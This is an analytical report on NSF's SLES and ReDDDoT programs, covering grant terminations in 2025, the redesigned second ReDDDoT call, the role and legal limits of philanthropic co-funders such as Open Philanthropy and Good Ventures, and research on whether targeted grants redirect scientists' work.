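On 18 April 2025 NSF (2025) published a new statement of priorities. It wrote that efforts to broaden participation in science "must aim to create opportunities for all Americans everywhere" and should not favour some groups over others. NSF also terminated grants that it considered out of line with its priorities, including grants on diversity, equity and inclusion, environmental justice, and misinformation, and researchers could not appeal. It returned pending proposals on the same grounds, some after outside experts had reviewed them.

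ReDDDoT was more exposed to this than SLES. Its awards included one on "Equity and Ethics in Genetics Innovation", one on "Indigenous Approaches to Computational Futures" and the three on digital content integrity, a subject close to misinformation. Some others were better protected than their titles might suggest. NSF said it could still support technology for people with disabilities, which would cover a workshop on access to education and jobs for people with physical disabilities.

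SLES projects were also at some risk. The Nebraska and Augusta researchers had promised priority consideration and mentoring for students from underrepresented minorities, a kind of preference that NSF now rejected. But the project seems to have continued, because FindGrants lists the same abstract, including that promise, under a new award number, 2612141, with an end date of July 2027. The number may have changed because a researcher moved to another university, since NSF often issues a new one in such cases.

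The Maryland privacy project appears not to have been terminated. When NSF terminates a grant, it moves the end date to the day of termination, and it still lists this award as active until September 2027.

The fate of most of the other awards is unconfirmed. NSF has published a list of terminated grants, and Grant Witness, a project by researchers and volunteers, tracks terminations and reinstatements of individual awards. Its founders warn that official lists can be wrong or out of date. For example, NSF's first list, in May 2025, included more than 90 grants whose termination dates were later than their scheduled end dates.

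On 23 June 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that the agency had terminated by form letter, and NSF restored 114 awards. The order would have covered researchers on both programs, since Berkeley and UCLA had SLES projects and four University of California campuses had ReDDDoT awards. Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, reported a new round of terminations in June 2026 and put the unspent value of all NSF grants then terminated at $762 million, more than 25 times what NSF announced for the first rounds of SLES and ReDDDoT together.

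### The second ReDDDoT call

NSF opened a second ReDDDoT competition in spring 2025. HigherGov's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies* lists a budget of $12 million for about 31 awards and a proposal deadline of 8 July. The budget was a quarter less than the $16 million planned for the first round.

The most visible change was in who should take part. NSF's goal went from empowering people "including economically disadvantaged and marginalized populations" in 2024 to "empowering all Americans to participate in technology development" in 2025. The new wording matches NSF's statement of 18 April, the day the call appeared on the government's grants website. But the University of Utah's *NSF Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT)* lists 3 April as the start of the application period, so NSF may have settled on the wording before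 it published the statement.

Much of the program stayed the same, including the call for mixed teams and the reference to "community values". NSF dropped the coordination networks and renamed the other grants. GrantExec's *Responsible Design, Development, and Deployment of Technologies (ReDDDoT) Program* lists six to eight "Execute" projects of $750,000 to $1.5 million, 14 to 16 "Explore" projects of up to $300,000, and five to seven workshops of up to $75,000. Workshops had a wider choice of topics in 2024 but now had to keep to the three priority areas.

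It is unclear whether the partner funders remained. The 2024 call listed all five at the top, but the published summaries of the 2025 call list none. This is weak evidence that the funders had left, because summaries often omit such details. NSF had no general objection to private partners, since it invited philanthropic foundations to work with it in its guidance that year.

No award from the second call is publicly known, 17 months after the deadline. NSF may have made awards without announcing them, or it may have cancelled the competition or returned the proposals. It had warned that all awards depended on the money Congress provided.

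### What NSF funds now

NSF has archived both SLES and a related call for research on ethical and responsible science that offered $5.4 million for 10 to 15 awards.

NSF still funds similar technical work through individual grants. One, listed by AI Analytics, supports a University of Colorado researcher developing mathematical tools to guarantee the safety of autonomous systems under uncertainty. Another, listed on FindGrants, covers defences against attacks on language models and robust ways to adapt foundation models. SLES would have excluded the work on attacks, and it funded little research on language or foundation models.

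AI Forge, a university research forum that NSF and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, announced in June 2026, may be the nearest thing to a successor. The only detailed account comes from a company that sells grant-writing software, so the details are provisional. According to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026), the two agencies govern the forum with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation as a third partner, and a non-profit administers it. Universities could receive about $750,000 to $3 million for projects of up to one year, with several awards annually. The grants would be at least as large as most SLES grants but much shorter. Griffin mentions no philanthropic funder, and the total budget was not public when he wrote.

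## How much say the funders had, and the dispute over private money

NSF alone chose which projects to fund in both SLES and ReDDDoT. The partner funders had more opportunity to influence the programs' topics, and perhaps whether the programs existed at all, but the public documents don't show how much influence they had.

### What the funders could see and do

| | SLES | ReDDDoT |
|---|---|---|
| Award decisions | NSF | NSF |
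| Merit review | Funders could only observe | Funders took no part and did not intend to observe panels |
| Proposals | Funders had access | NSF could share information on those under consideration |
| Reviews, without the reviewers' names | Funders had access | NSF could share them |
| Projects' annual and final reports | NSF shares them with the funders | No provision for sharing |
| Funders' employees | Could not take part in proposals | No ban stated |

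NSF said the SLES ban on funders' employees also covered unpaid collaboration and letters of support. A letter from Open Philanthropy would have shown reviewers which proposal a donor preferred.

ReDDDoT's funders were less involved in the selection but not entirely excluded. NSF could show them proposals still "under consideration for funding", before it had decided on them, but did not say whether they could comment informally. They had also promised annual contributions, so a funder that disliked the choices could in principle have withheld its next payment, though none is known to have done so. Good Ventures recorded its SLES grant in April 2023, a month before the first proposals were due, which left it little to bargain with unless it planned to give again.

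A grantmaker that can see proposals but not vote on them can still fund good ones that NSF turns down. *Partnerships*, a Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) report on a 2015 workshop for NSF and private foundations, describes how NSF helped the Gates Foundation do this in BREAD, their joint program on farming in developing countries. When reviewers liked a proposal that was too practical for NSF, officials asked the researcher whether Gates could get in touch, and nobody refused. It is unknown whether Open Philanthropy funded any proposal that NSF had rejected for SLES.

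At the same workshop, NSF's lawyers warned that the Privacy Act protects reviews, and that researchers might feel they had to agree if NSF asked to share theirs. NSF's current template for partnership agreements, the *Memorandum of Intent* (2026), holds partner staff who see such material to the same conflict-of-interest standards as NSF staff and reviewers. The agreements for SLES and ReDDDoT have not been found, so it is unclear whether they had the same terms.

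### The law on gifts to NSF

Under the federal statute *General authority of Foundation*, NSF may accept donated money only if the donor sets no restriction beyond requiring that it be used for one or more of the agency's general purposes. Those purposes are as broad as promoting the progress of science. In 2007 Congress added an exception for gifts to specific prize competitions in basic research, but neither program was a prize competition. On its page for donors, NSF calls a contribution an "unconditional gift".

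On a plain reading, Good Ventures could not have required NSF to spend its $5 million contribution on AI safety, let alone on a particular team. Yet NSF wrote that the ReDDDoT funders were contributing "for the purpose of funding proposals awarded under this solicitation", which sounds like a restriction. Both can be true if NSF and the donor first agree on a program, and the donor then gives the money without a binding condition and trusts NSF to follow the plan. It is not known whether NSF did this. Sandra Scholar, an NSF lawyer, told the 2015 workshop that the agency could often find a lawful way to meet a foundation's goals if the foundation came to it early.

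Donors can also give through an intermediary. The Federation of American Scientists' *Philanthropy Partnerships Summit Report* covers a September 2025 meeting between NSF and 27 philanthropic organisations. Participants described routing money through a fiscal sponsor when a donor's requirements clash with federal rules, so that the donor can keep its own expectations about outcomes and reporting. ReDDDoT's $4 million came through a fiscal sponsor, New Venture Fund, but the funders had set up their pool there years earlier and may have used it simply because it was convenient.

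The law therefore prevents a donor from restricting NSF after making a gift, but a donor can still help design the program beforehand, which leaves little need for restrictions later.

### Who set the scope, and who had the idea

NSF now invites partners to help define programs, and it advertises the chance to create new ones as a benefit of partnership. It describes a process in four stages: early talks, a memorandum of intent, design and delivery. In the design stage, NSF and the partner "co-develop the program focus" and agree how involved the partner will be with proposals and grantees. This is current practice, and earlier partners may have had less influence or more, since the office that handles such partnerships dates from 2024, after SLES had begun.

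Neither solicitation shows who drafted the scope, and the wording of the SLES call is consistent with the interests of both Open Philanthropy and NSF. Open Philanthropy would have wanted the call to address systems that competently pursue the wrong objective and to exclude projects that improve safety only by improving accuracy. The NSF computing divisions that ran the program would naturally have emphasized precise specifications and proof. NSF wrote of "joint goals", which could mean that the donor supplied half the text or only approved it.

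The funders' interests show fairly clearly in one part of ReDDDoT. Among the activities it would consider, NSF listed work in "public interest technology", which is the name of the field that Ford and the others had been building. But universities had used the term for years, so NSF staff could have chosen it without prompting. Congress more obviously influenced the rest of the program. NSF took ReDDDoT's three priority areas from a list of ten key technologies in the CHIPS and Science Act, and wrote that the program was aligned with another section of the same law.

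It is also unknown who first suggested either program. The idea need not come from the donor, and for BREAD, NSF made the first approach. In 2007 Machi Dilworth, an NSF division director, heard that a former colleague was moving to the Gates Foundation and called him to propose working together. Another NSF official, Jane Silverthorne, then had to write a grant proposal to Gates "just like anybody else". A Gates program officer worked on it with her, so the foundation also helped to shape the plan. Each side put in $24 million over five years.

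The question matters because most of the money was public. If NSF would not have created SLES without the gift, Good Ventures' $5 million moved $15 million of public money into the subject. If NSF would have spent the $15 million on the program anyway, the gift only made the program a third larger. ReDDDoT probably depended less on its donors for its existence, since Congress had asked for work of this kind. NSF also seems to have had its own reasons for SLES, given the need for safety in robotics and control.

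### Whether grants of this size change what researchers do

Shaping a call for proposals gives a donor little influence unless researchers change their work in response. Economists and other scholars have measured how much targeted funding changes researchers' work.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists respond when the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, asks for proposals on a set topic. He found that getting scientists to change direction even slightly takes a substantial amount of money. According to the American Economic Association's summary, *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists respond to larger sums, but they respond much more to whether a topic resembles their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity affected whether scientists applied about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile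 did.

The abstract of an earlier draft of the paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), puts the cost of getting a scientist to change topic by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference", at an extra $1 million a year. The largest grants were about $375,000 a year from SLES and $500,000 a year from ReDDDoT, whose planning grants were about $150,000 a year. The comparison is rough, because the $1 million figure is not in the published abstract and medical laboratories have different costs from computing groups. But it suggests that both programs mainly attracted people whose work was already close to the topic. The first SLES awards are consistent with this, since many went to projects on control, verification and robots.

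Three other studies looked at researchers' topics before and after a grant:

| Study | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* | Scientists with US Department of Energy or NSF grants, and similar scientists without them | Funded scientists' papers moved closer to the grant topic |
| Madsen and Nielsen | 10,475 UK grant recipients, some on topics the funder set and some on topics of their own | Slightly larger shift on the funder's topics, then a tendency to revert |
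| *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* | Winners, rejected applicants and non-applicants for a Swedish foundation's calls | Applicants moved towards the topic, with no significant difference between winners and losers |

*Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* is the closest match, because it includes NSF grants. The effect was largest for ARPA-E, an energy research agency that tries to attract newcomers. Madsen and Nielsen's *Do thematic funding instruments lead researchers in new directions?* covered physics, engineering and bioscience. According to Nielsen's summary, archived by Knowledge Pixels, both groups tended to return to their old interests when the funding ended. If this holds for SLES, whose longest grants last four years, some of its researchers will soon do the same.

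The Swedish result is the most surprising. *Do mission-oriented grant schemes shape the direction of science?* compares changes over time, which removes fixed differences between funded and rejected applicants. If rejected applicants shift towards the topic as much as funded ones, the money may matter less than the call for proposals. Applicants spend months thinking about a new topic, and they may continue some of that work after being rejected. If so, SLES and ReDDDoT could have influenced many more people than they funded. But scientists who were already moving towards a topic are also more likely to apply, and if that explains the shift, the call would have changed nothing.

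*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) concludes that shifts away from familiar areas could also make research less influential. Myers was more optimistic because more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which he estimated might more than offset the extra expense.

None of these studies measures whether a private donor changed a public agency's agenda. NSF has hired two research organisations, Westat and RAND, to evaluate its partnerships with companies, and the interviewers ask whether the company's involvement influenced a project's scope, according to NSF's *Project Level Protocol for Treatment Projects*. Westat's *Email for Treatment Projects* confirms that the evaluation is about private industry. Philanthropies may behave differently because they have no product to sell.

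*Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (Shekhtman, Gates and Barabási, 2022), the best account of philanthropic money, does not measure funders' influence on research topics either. It used tax forms from 685,397 non-profits to trace 926,124 grants worth $208 billion between 2010 and 2019. By the end of that period, giving to universities and research institutions had reached about $30 billion a year, though only 30% to 40% of donations to universities were specifically for research. The $9 million that NSF received for SLES and ReDDDoT is about 0.03% of that $30 billion.

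Shekhtman and colleagues also found that 35% of grants stayed in the donor's home state, compared with about 5% expected if location made no difference, and that 69% of funding relationships continued the next year. A national NSF competition avoids this preference for local recipients because researchers the donor has never met can apply. It doesn't spread money evenly, though. The top 200 recipients received 80% of NIH and NSF grants but only about a third of philanthropic ones.

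### Objections and replies

At the 2015 workshop, MSRI director David Eisenbud recalled a time when researchers accused NSF of "bargain-hunting", or choosing applicants who brought the most matching funds over those with the best science. NSF now forbids applicants to offer such funds in their budgets, and both the SLES and ReDDDoT calls included this ban. But the ban does not cover a philanthropy that offers to share the cost of a whole program, which creates a similar temptation for NSF. Siegel Family Endowment was drawn to co-funding partly because it could attract public money.

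NSF's defenders point to peer review. Workshop participants argued that a partner's money lets the agency fund good proposals it would otherwise decline, at a time when it was funding only 23% of proposals. Jennifer Pearl, an NSF program director, added that a partnership needs a better reason than both sides having money and liking science. These are good answers to the charge that donors buy grants for favoured researchers, but they are weaker on the choice of subject, because reviewers can only compare the proposals a call attracts. SLES reviewers, for example, could not move the $15 million of public money to computer security if they thought it would do more good there.

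A broader worry is that a few billionaires will distort the national research agenda with their personal preferences. The workshop report, written years before either program existed, attributes this worry to the popular press. In the case of SLES, the worry would be that Open Philanthropy's interest in very advanced AI narrows what counts as safety. Roytburg and Miller describe critics of AI safety who make a similar complaint about the field as a whole, not SLES specifically.

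The SLES record gives this complaint little support, because NSF's examples and most of the known awards concerned present-day systems. If Open Philanthropy tried to turn the program towards superhuman AI, it mostly failed. The call did define safety narrowly in another way, as properties that engineers can specify and test, but computer scientists at NSF could easily have wanted that themselves.

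Supporters of private money reply that donors pay for neglected subjects. Cynthia Atherton of the Heising-Simons Foundation told the workshop that foundations look for "gaps that won't be met unless there's private money". The Universities Research Association (URA, 2026) makes the same case for early-stage and interdisciplinary work, which can later grow with broader support. Science Philanthropy Alliance (2025) adds that private donors are flexible and tolerate risk. All three have an interest in more giving, but URA and the Alliance both say that philanthropy cannot replace federal funding. The argument fits ReDDDoT well, since its mixed teams fall between disciplines. For SLES it depends on later support, without which a seed grant is of limited use. Participants in 2015 already feared that funders' preference for novelty would produce programs without lasting support, and NSF closed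 SLES after its two planned rounds.

Another objection is that several of the donors owe their wealth to technology companies, and might prefer research that treats harm as a design fault to research that concludes a product should not exist. This objection applies to technology philanthropy in general, and it has some force for ReDDDoT because the program's suggested topics included codes of conduct, ethical guidelines and audits. But NSF also invited research on how communities can govern technology, and a team was free to conclude that a community would be better off without a system.

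Having five private funders made it harder for any one donor to impose its view on ReDDDoT. This protection is weaker than it may seem, because every funder's fortune except Ford's is closely connected with computing. SLES lacked this protection because its private money came from one couple. Researchers in both programs must at least name the private funders in their publications, so readers can consider for themselves whether the funding influenced the work.

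That acknowledgement also benefits the donors by placing their names beside NSF's. Foundations value what the workshop report calls the agency's "stamp of approval", and a critic could object that it gives private priorities public authority without voters' consent. InfluenceWatch makes a political version of this objection in its complaint about the ReDDDoT funders' pool. Donors may soon ask for more say. Participants at the 2025 summit saw value in shared review and joint selection, the part of the process that NSF closed to donors in SLES and ReDDDoT.

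The defence of ReDDDoT is that Congress had authorised the subject and that elected governments keep control of the agency. The extent of that control was clear in 2025, when NSF adopted new priorities and terminated grants. At the summit that September, foundations worried about unpredictable federal budgets and about whether their missions still matched NSF's, especially on diversity and equity. The current template agreement would not reassure them, since it is not legally enforceable and either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The law requires gifts to be unrestricted, so a donor would probably have no legal claim if NSF changed direction after taking the money.
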